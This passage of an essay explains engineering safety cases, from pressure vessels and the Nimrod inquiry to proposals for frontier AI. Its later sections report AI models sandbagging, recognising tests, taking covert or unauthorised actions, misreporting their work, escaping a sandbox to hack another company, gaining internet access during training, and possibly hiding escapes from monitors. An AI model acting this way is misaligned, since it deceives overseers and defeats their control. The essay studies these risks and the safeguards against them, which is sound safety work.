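Next, the company lists the hazards. A team that includes the people who will run and repair the vessel goes through it pipe by pipe, asking what would happen with too much pressure, too little flow or no flow. They also consider corrosion, a nearby fire, a lorry hitting the vessel and a welder opening it by mistake. The rest of this example follows only one hazard, in which the controller fails and the compressor keeps pumping until the vessel bursts.

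The team then estimates from records that a controller of this type will let the pressure rise too far about once in ten years. It assumes that a burst would always kill the person who lives next to the works. The company decides to tolerate a burst rate of 5 in 100,000 a year, which is half of HSE's upper limit for a member of the public and leaves the other half for the remaining hazards. The company must reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable.

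Once in ten years is far too often, so the vessel needs a separate protection system that cuts off the gas when the pressure gets too high. If p is the chance that this system fails when the vessel needs it, then

0.1 × p ≤ 0.00005 per year

so p can be at most 0.0005, or 1 failure in 2,000 demands. This figure becomes a safety requirement. Engineers usually express it using IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which sorts protection of this kind into four safety integrity levels:

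| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The vessel needs a level 3 system, but meeting level 3 is not enough by itself. A level 3 system can fail almost once in 1,000 demands, which would allow a burst rate of nearly 1 in 10,000 a year, twice what the company will tolerate.

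The engineers choose two shut-off valves in a row, each with its own pressure sensor, so that either can stop the gas. Suppose each valve seizes about once in 50 years, and nobody notices until the next test. With one test a year, a seized valve stays stuck for six months on average, so each valve is out of action about 1% of the time. If the two seize independently, both will be stuck about 1/7,500 of the time. That is slightly more than 1% of 1%, because both are most likely to be stuck just before a test. The requirement seems to be met by a wide margin.

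But dirt in the gas could jam both valves at once. If a tenth of all seizures have a shared cause, the two valves will fail together on about 1 demand in 900, and the design misses its target. Testing every three months instead of every year cuts this to about 1 in 3,900, which gives a burst rate of about 2.6 in 100,000 a year.

The company can now write down its claims. The top one is that the vessel is acceptably safe to store this gas at this site. It depends on smaller claims, including these:

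| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team has found the serious hazards | People who know the plant searched every part of it | Notes of the search, accident reports from similar vessels | A hazard that nobody has met before |
| The pressure rises too far at most once in ten years | The same controllers fail at this rate elsewhere | The maker's failure records | Whether conditions elsewhere are similar |
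| The valves fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000 | The calculation above | Valve failure records, analysis of the gas | Whether only a tenth of seizures have a shared cause |
| Staff test the valves every three months | Managers schedule and check the tests | Signed test records | Staff may skip tests when they are busy |

The doubt about shared causes deserves the most attention. If shared causes account for a quarter of seizures instead of a tenth, the valves will fail together on about 1 demand in 1,600, and the design will miss its target even with the extra tests. An independent reviewer should ask where the tenth came from and whether the failure records describe valves like these. Wilkinson warns that companies have plenty of data on ordinary valves, but that this data may not apply to the very large, individually made ones at gas terminals.

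The company has to keep checking the case after the vessel enters service. Suppose the controller lets the pressure rise too far three times in the first two years, and the valves work each time. Nobody is hurt, but the estimate of once in ten years is almost certainly wrong, because at that rate the chance of three or more such events in two years would be about 1 in 900. At three events in two years, the burst rate would be nearly eight times the tolerable one, and the company should stop using the vessel until it has fixed the controller.

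### Drawing the argument

A real safety case may have hundreds of claims, which are hard to keep track of in prose. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the modern theory to two groups in the 1990s, one at the University of York and one at the consultancy Adelard. Both used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people support claims in everyday argument, and each developed a way to draw a safety case as a diagram.

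Adelard calls its approach claims-arguments-evidence, or CAE. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts. An argument is the rule that connects the two. People tend to leave the argument out because it seems obvious. A test report may show that a valve closed 500 times out of 500 on the maker's rig, but this supports the claim about the chemical works only if the gas on the rig was as dirty as the gas on site. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer challenge it.

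In York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is drawn as a rectangle and called a goal. The top rectangle would contain the claim that the vessel is acceptably safe. A parallelogram beneath it would hold the strategy, such as "argue over each hazard in turn", and arrows would lead down to a smaller goal for each hazard. Circles at the bottom point to the evidence. Boxes with rounded ends at the side give the context, such as the site and the gas supplier, and ovals hold assumptions. A diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet, so a reader can see where the argument is unfinished.

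Drawings can also mislead, because a false claim in a rectangle looks as solid as a true one. Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN at York, warned in 2008 that complex, coloured diagrams dazzle people and make them overconfident.

### Where the numbers in standards come from

When an engineer says that a system is safe to "one in a billion", the figure could be a target, the result of a calculation or a count of real failures. Almost all the figures in safety standards are targets, and companies usually use calculations to show that they meet them.

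Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, less than one in a billion flying hours, started from a measurement. In the records that regulators used, large aircraft had a serious accident about once in a million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. If new designs were to do no worse, such faults could cause at most one accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that about 100 different failures could each destroy an aircraft. They divided the allowance equally:

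(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 in a billion hours

If an aircraft actually has 1,000 such failures, each could meet the target, yet together they could cause ten times as many accidents as regulators intended.

No test programme could run long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so manufacturers combine the measured failure rates of parts, as the engineers did for the valves. They do not calculate a rate for software. They show that they have met the objectives in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, which cover how the company plans, reviews and tests its work. The most critical programs have 71 objectives. People judge that a program developed this way is good enough for a system that may fail only once in a billion hours, but nobody has measured how meeting the objectives affects the failure rate.

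Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, sets targets for several kinds of accident. For an accident that would kill 100 people or more, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year, and ONR aims for less than 1 in 10 million. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case but sets no acceptable crash rate. It lists many dangers and common mistakes for developers to consider, and requires them to choose measurements that will show whether the claims in the case are true on the road. Suppose a case claims that the car fails to notice one pedestrian in a million. If the fleet's records show ten in a million, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt.

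| Standard | Figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 3 | Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | Design target that engineers check by calculating from measured failure rates |
| IEC 61508, level 4, for systems that run continuously | Less than 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours | Design target, checked in the same way |
| Civil aviation | Less than 1 catastrophic failure of each kind in a billion hours | Design target based partly on old accident rates, checked by calculation |
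| ONR, accidents killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year, aiming for 1 in 10 million | Target for a calculated risk |
| UL 4600 | None | The developer sets its own limits and measures performance on the road |

A regulator can check a safety target by counting accidents only when accidents are fairly frequent, as with car crashes. Serious accidents involving reactors and aircraft systems are too rare for this, so a company that reports meeting a target is relying on its model's predictions.

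### The Nimrod

One of the most notorious safety cases was written for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

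The aircraft's manufacturer had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from his report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. He found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. During that time the RAF had fitted equipment for refuelling in mid-air and had begun to fly the ageing aircraft much harder, so its early record was weak evidence of the risk in 2006.

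In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other failings in the Nimrod safety case. It did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in preparing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

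He found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote documents long enough to have a "thud factor" and to justify their invoices, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones. Auditors checked that the consultants had followed the right process, but not whether the argument was any good. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

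Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases invaluable if people used them properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because someone who sets out to prove that an aircraft is safe will look for reassurance. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them and kept the old name.

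XV230's safety case gave officials a reason to believe that somebody had dealt with the danger of a hot pipe next to fuel. The safety case did not create that danger, and the RAF might have lost the aircraft even without one. A simple rule that fuel near hot pipes needs fire protection might have protected the crew better.

### Can people argue fairly for their own product?

Leveson thinks the method itself is flawed, because a safety case asks engineers to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. People already tend to do this, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks most published safety cases are wrong as a result, and that reviewers have the same bias because they begin by reading an argument for safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write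 a safety case without this bias.

Wilkinson agreed in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the bias is real, and said this is why Britain and Australia rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He added that rules have a similar weakness, because they in effect promise safety to anyone who follows them. His answer depends on a strong regulator, and Leveson thinks the resources needed would be impractical in many countries, including the United States. Ladkin (2014), also in *NYTimes*, asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it does not affect the company engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. Since then, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners have crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's own staff had done much of the safety assessment in that role, and rules did not protect them from confirmation bias.

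In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues examined three published safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a Swiss site for nuclear waste, and found fallacies in all three. A typical fallacy is to treat the absence of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none. For example, a company that has built only two vessels might argue that they are safe because neither has burst. Three documents are too few to show how common such errors are, and a fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. But the reviewers could find the errors only because the reasoning had been written down.

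### Have safety cases prevented accidents?

Preparing a safety case has led companies to change their offshore installations. Wilkinson describes an operator that built a separate platform for its living quarters 70 metres from the main one, choosing the distance by calculating the effects of a ruptured pipe. Another realised that long stretches of its pressure relief pipework had no emergency shut-off valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. On a third platform, engineers had used a risk calculation to argue that a gas pipeline beside the living quarters needed no changes. Experienced engineers disagreed, and the company strengthened the blast walls and the pipeline's supports.

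These stories come from Wilkinson, a supporter who helped run the North Sea regime and later designed Australia's. He also cites a 1995 Aberdeen University study, which found that the offshore regulations had made companies more aware of risk and better at managing it. A 2003 review for HSE found that some firms had never before examined their operations so systematically. Both studies describe how people work, and neither shows that deaths fell.

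Accident figures are of limited help in judging whether the regulations worked. Companies had produced oil or gas in British waters for about 25 years before the regulations arrived, and Piper Alpha was the only disaster of its scale in that time. There has not been another in the 33 years since. But if the regulations had changed nothing, and such disasters happened once in 25 years on average, there would still have been a 27% chance of none. Minor injuries are frequent enough to track, but they do not predict explosions. HSE also tried to compare a system of independent checks on offshore equipment with the certificates it replaced, but could not separate the system's effects from those of other changes.

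Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson points out that she gave no source and that the North Sea figures do not support her claim. In any case, drilling for oil in a storm is more dangerous than many other jobs, however governments regulate it.

Leveson's best example is the US Navy. In *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011), she told senators that the Navy had lost a submarine every two or three years until the *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a strict inspection programme that does not use safety cases, and she said it had not lost a submarine since. It did lose the *Scorpion* in 1968, with 99 men on board, but it had not yet certified that submarine under SUBSAFE. The record is still remarkable. Wilkinson objects that one organisation runs a few classes of similar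 submarines, so it can write detailed rules for them, while nearly every oil platform has its own design. This suggests that detailed rules work better for fleets of similar machines and safety cases for unusual ones, but nobody has tested this by comparing the two approaches.

Habli and colleagues, who belong to the research group that did the most to promote safety cases, admit that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They say the same is true of most safety methods, and that it is more useful to ask whether a safety case does more good than spending the same money on something else. They write that, at the very worst, work on a safety case costs money and gives engineers the impression that it is valuable.

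### Making room for doubt

Several reforms are meant to counter bias by having engineers argue against their own claims. Philosophers call a reason for doubting an argument a defeater. For example, engineers might claim that a valve in a pressure vessel will close when needed. One defeater is that dirt could jam the valve, which would make the claim false. Another is that the technician may have signed for tests he never ran, which would make the evidence unreliable. A third is that the gas on the test rig was cleaner than the gas in the vessel, so even genuine test results may not support the claim. In eliminative argumentation, a method from the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, engineers write down as many defeaters as they can and become more confident in the claim as they rule them out. Ruling out nine doubts in ten does not make a claim 90% certain, because the remaining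 doubt may be the most serious.

Other researchers want to attach a probability to each claim and calculate how confident people should be in the whole case. Suppose the top claim depends on 20 smaller claims all being true, and you are 95% sure of each. If your doubts about them are independent, you should be only 36% sure that all 20 are true. If the doubts all come from one source, such as a worry that the team is incompetent, you can be 95% sure. If exactly one of the 20 claims must be false and you cannot tell which, your confidence should be zero. The result depends almost entirely on how the doubts are related, which engineers rarely know. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Most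 of the techniques' inventors had offered only an example in which the answer looked plausible.

Since 2020, Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby have combined some of these ideas in an approach called Assurance 2.0. They want the conclusion of every step in the argument to be necessarily true if the claims beneath it are true. Safety case writers have to search for defeaters, record how they answered each one and list any remaining doubts. They can stop when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

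Assurance 2.0 also separates what a piece of evidence measures from what people conclude from it. For example, engineers might measure that the valve closed in all 500 tests and conclude that it will close at the chemical works. To judge whether the tests support that conclusion, they ask how much more likely the results would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. A valve that jams only in dirty gas would also pass 500 tests in clean gas, so those tests cannot distinguish it from a good one. An engineer who asks this question would order tests with dirty gas instead of being reassured by the 500 successes.

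The method still depends on people to think of the right doubts and act on them. The Nimrod's safety case left some dangers unresolved, including the one that destroyed XV230, and officials signed off the safety case anyway. Besides recording doubts, the process needs someone with the power to keep the aircraft on the ground until engineers have resolved them.

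## Can a safety case be made for frontier AI?

In 2024, two groups of researchers proposed that companies write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, wanted developers to argue that a system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe when used in a particular way. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, thought that safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate companies.

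Clymer and colleagues describe three main arguments a developer can make: that the system is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. A bank vault is safe from a child because she can't open it, from a jailed safe-breaker because he can't reach it, and from its own locksmith because she is honest. For systems far more capable than people, they add a fourth argument, in which the developer relies on the advice of other AI systems that have earned trust.

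They counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Human extinction would meet this definition, but a permanent dictatorship could begin with few deaths and little damage, so a safety case based on this definition might overlook it.

### From the top claim to the test result

Arthur Goemans and colleagues worked out the argument from inability for computer hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A company might fill in their template like this, with invented details:

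1. The top claim is that the model's hacking abilities pose no unacceptable risk when customers use it through the company's website.
2. The company lists ways in which those abilities could cause serious harm, and makes a claim about each. One claim is that the model could not help an inexperienced criminal attack a hospital's network.
3. Nobody can test this on a real hospital, so experts choose 50 smaller tasks that the criminal would need help with. Researchers call these proxy tasks.
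4. The company decides how to run the test. The model gets the same tools as a customer and ten attempts at each task.
5. The model fails all 500 attempts.

The company then argues that a model that failed the tests can't do the tasks, that a model that can't do the tasks can't help with the attack, and that a model that can't help with any of the listed attacks poses no unacceptable risk. The first inference is the weakest, because experts have no reliable way to look inside a model and see whether it can do more than it did in the tests. The list of attacks may also be incomplete, and a criminal may find a route that avoids all 50 tasks, but experts can add more attacks and tasks. The published template uses evidence to directly support a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and Feakins and colleagues object that an argument should connect the two.

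If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, that rules out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate is 1%, the model has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts, but a criminal who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI lists five ways such tests can mislead. Two make a model look more capable than it is, because it has exploited a loophole in the scoring or has already seen the answers. Those errors would only make the company too cautious. The other three can make a dangerous model look harmless, because it refuses the task, the task is broken, or the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A company can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse and ask people to check that each task has a solution, but sandbagging is harder to rule out.

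An argument from inability also stops working once models become capable enough. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its policy on severe risks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company could then no longer base a safety case on the model's inability to do serious harm by hacking. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) describes a hypothetical case of this kind, in which the developer can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately underperform on tests and undermine the people monitoring it. The sketches rely instead on examining the model's inner workings, on controls around it, and on what its training would have encouraged it to do.

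### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave well because it detects that someone is testing it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how people will score or supervise it, rather than about the task itself. Metagaming is harmless on its own, but a model can't deliberately evade monitoring without it.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, describes training models to reason about explicit rules against deceiving people. In tests, OpenAI's model o3 took covert, forbidden actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made them misbehave less. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. Feakins and colleagues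 cite the result as an example of risk reduction and suggest that the developer might accept what remains as residual risk. To do so, the developer would need to know how large that risk is in real use, which the tests may not measure.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model can do something dangerous. A capable model that did its best would fail the company's tests only 5% of the time. If the model fails them, the chance that it is capable drops to about 5%. But if there is a 20% chance that a capable model would recognise the tests and fail deliberately, the same result leaves a 19% chance that it is capable. More tests of the same kind could never bring this below about 17%, because a model that was hiding its ability would fail them all.

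A bad result on an alignment test is more informative than a good one, because a model gains little by appearing untrustworthy. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest about what it had done and took actions that users had not authorised. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would withhold a dangerous model that customers wanted.

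Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in new ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company concluded that gradual deployment works. That conclusion is reasonable for mistakes a company can undo, but an existential safety case has to cover irreversible ones.

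Developers can watch for metagaming in the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI warns that a model may stop writing down such thoughts during training, so fewer mentions could mean that it is less aware of being tested or that it hides this awareness better. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidance recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which work must stop. The guidance also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model does not learn to write whatever they reward.

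### When containment failed

If a model is capable of causing harm, its developer has to show that safeguards would prevent that harm. One common safeguard is a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case that relied on the sandbox holding would have been wrong. OpenAI realised that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

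In August, OpenAI cited the incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. But on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the new restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

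On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's current practices. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, behind several barriers, and monitors them in most settings, including whenever its own staff use them with tools. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that engineers can find and close the gaps. This exercise is sensible, but it depends on the models doing their best, and a model that recognised that it was being tested could find a gap and not use it.

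Several layers of protection are much better than one only if they rarely fail together. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox once in 1,000 runs, and monitors miss 1 escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in 100,000 runs. But a model capable of escaping may also be capable of hiding its escape. If the monitors miss half of all escapes, one goes unnoticed every 2,000 runs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Models that learned from similar data may overlook the same things, just as dirt could jam both valves on a pressure vessel.

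Monitoring also takes time. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its automated systems detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they had to pause the work. OpenAI says it can now stop a model within 35 seconds of being ordered to, but under the August rules an hour could pass before anyone gave that order. A safety case that relied on this system would have to show that nothing irreversible could happen in the meantime. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, which gives a company under pressure a reason to do less of it.

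### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at York, think most safety cases for AI start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. By contrast, published AI safety cases usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the developer found nothing wrong with it. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to deployment decisions, but said others could adapt it to training.

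Feakins and colleagues add that supporters justify safety cases for AI by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation. AI developers lose that justification if they leave out the methods those industries rely on. The justification was never very strong, since Ibrahim Habli, one of Feakins's co-authors, admitted in 2020 that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor.

Feakins and colleagues' other main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to begin with catastrophes and leave out smaller harms, whereas an engineer's safety case starts from a list of hazards. Suppose a developer gives a model a goal that doesn't quite match what people want. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. An engineer would record the mismatch as a hazard from the start,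 because small accidents may show how a large one could happen.

A worked example in Goal Structuring Notation has as its top goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. Below that goal are two hazardous events. In the first, the model has abilities that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well only because doing so serves those aims. For each event, the developer makes separate arguments about what it did during development, at deployment and after release, and supports each argument with evidence.

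For weapons, the developer starts with the training data, which are too extensive for anyone to remove all the dangerous information they contain. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings to discourage harmful answers. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, and also that training on human ratings can make models flatter their users.

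The example gives an engineer more to question than a list of test scores does. If a later test finds dangerous knowledge, she can ask whether the developer should have filtered the data better. But the example covers only two of many hazards, and it doesn't show how far this work would reduce the risk of extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to count as infinitely severe. They suggest handling this with the ALARP test, which compares the cost of further precautions with their benefit. That doesn't work if the harm is infinite, because no precaution could then cost too much. If the harm is finite, someone has to decide how large it is. ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the precautions cost, and the example doesn't set one.

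Lee and colleagues explain why AI developers can't simply copy engineers' safety cases. A designer specifies what an aircraft part should do before anyone builds it, whereas an AI developer trains a model and then finds out what it can do. New abilities may appear when users give the model different tools or instructions. If a business builds a product on another company's model, that company may also change the model without notice, leaving the business's safety case out of date.

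They therefore propose a template with reusable kinds of claims, arguments and evidence, and patterns for four common situations in AI. Developers may have to discover a model's abilities by testing it, judge it without knowing the right answers, update the case whenever the model changes, or decide whether it has passed a threshold. They also want separate bodies to check completed cases and keep a register of them.

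Lee and colleagues try their approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Comparison works reasonably well there because officials already evaluate tenders, so an agency can ask whether the AI does any worse than they do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may ever have certified the existing method as safe. For a system more capable than any person, there is no existing method to compare it with, certified or not. A developer could compare it with the previous model, but that would be reassuring only if the previous model was safe.

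### Could anyone finish one in time?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raised a more practical doubt in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He argued that companies racing to build very powerful AI probably won't produce a rigorous case that the existential risk is very low. They would need time to do the research and would have to be willing to stop development until they had done it.

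*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) proposes that companies instead publish their evidence and their estimate of the danger, whether or not the evidence suggests that the system is safe. It argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", a complaint close to Leveson's about confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so the complaint applies only to cases written at the end to justify a decision. That is true of a well-made case, but a case can be badly made without anyone intending it, as the Nimrod's was, and AI companies are under far more pressure to finish quickly.

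Other supporters make a more modest claim. In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute accept that basic questions are still open, including what the top claim should be. The institute's researchers have published several incomplete "sketches" of safety cases, which can still be useful because the claims that nobody can support show which research is missing. On this view, failing to complete a safety case for a powerful model would be an important result, provided the company then did not build the model.

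Hilton and colleagues and their critics at York also disagree about how much a company's culture matters. According to Feakins and colleagues, Hilton's group implies that arguments about organisation and training culture are relevant mainly for less capable systems. The York group thinks that a more capable system needs a more careful organisation. Both are partly right. A careful company is more likely to notice that something is wrong and to stop, but being careful doesn't show that a model nobody understands is safe. Aviation's software standard has a similar weakness because it also relies on a careful process.

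OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence that a company will stop work for safety reasons. But they lasted days or weeks, and Greenblatt's doubt concerns research that may take years. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that when OpenAI proposed the limits in November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

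### Who sets the threshold?

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must set risk acceptance criteria. The company must define tiers of risk, largely by what a model can do, explain how it will judge whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, and allow a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead with the model. The Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so one signatory could accept a risk that another would reject. The company must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test the model.

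OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company models severe risks before deployment, using sources such as tests, outside research and investigations of earlier incidents. An official who disagrees with the result can challenge the company's reasoning, but can't point to a numerical limit in the Code that it has exceeded.

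Anthropic's first risk report, a 2025 pilot on whether its models might sabotage people's work, put the risk of a catastrophic outcome at "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed it. Anthropic made such reports a central part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the same revision dropped the company's promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can therefore admit to a serious danger in a risk report, as Greenblatt wanted, and still continue development.

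On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The guidance covers three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment, and live monitoring. It partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late, but it does not cover deployment or the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text.

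The most useful ideas in the guidance concern who may object. 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. If somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it. Mowshowitz wrote that he didn't know whether this would be enough, but that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

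A written dissent might have helped the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, and a veto certainly would have. But everyone with a veto at OpenAI works for the company. If each of three reviewers independently had a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run, the run would get past all three only one time in eight. Reviewers who read the same documents and feel the same commercial pressure are likely to make the same mistake, so the chance of the run getting past them could be much closer to one in two.

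The November post describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and another before public release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board "may" oversee them, whereas a nuclear operator's licence makes the regulator's review mandatory.

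| Document | Who sets the threshold? | Who accepts the residual risk? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company, which must justify it | The company | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR reviewed the pilot report |
| OpenAI's September guidance | OpenAI | Senior leaders, each with a veto | A dissenting colleague, internal overseers and auditors |
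| OpenAI's November post | OpenAI | OpenAI | An internal advisory group and a board committee, if asked |

None of these arrangements gives the decision to the people who would bear the risk, or to a government acting for them. The companies also have not adopted a numerical limit on extinction risk like Stuart Russell's 1 in 100 million a year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Mowshowitz reports that it may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body could stop each company from choosing the threshold that suits its own model, though the three would still be setting limits for themselves.

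Outside checking has advanced further. In November 2026, OpenAI named four independent evaluators that will work with its internal models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model, and can question the engineers. This is much closer to how a good reviewer would examine a pressure vessel than testing the finished product would be.

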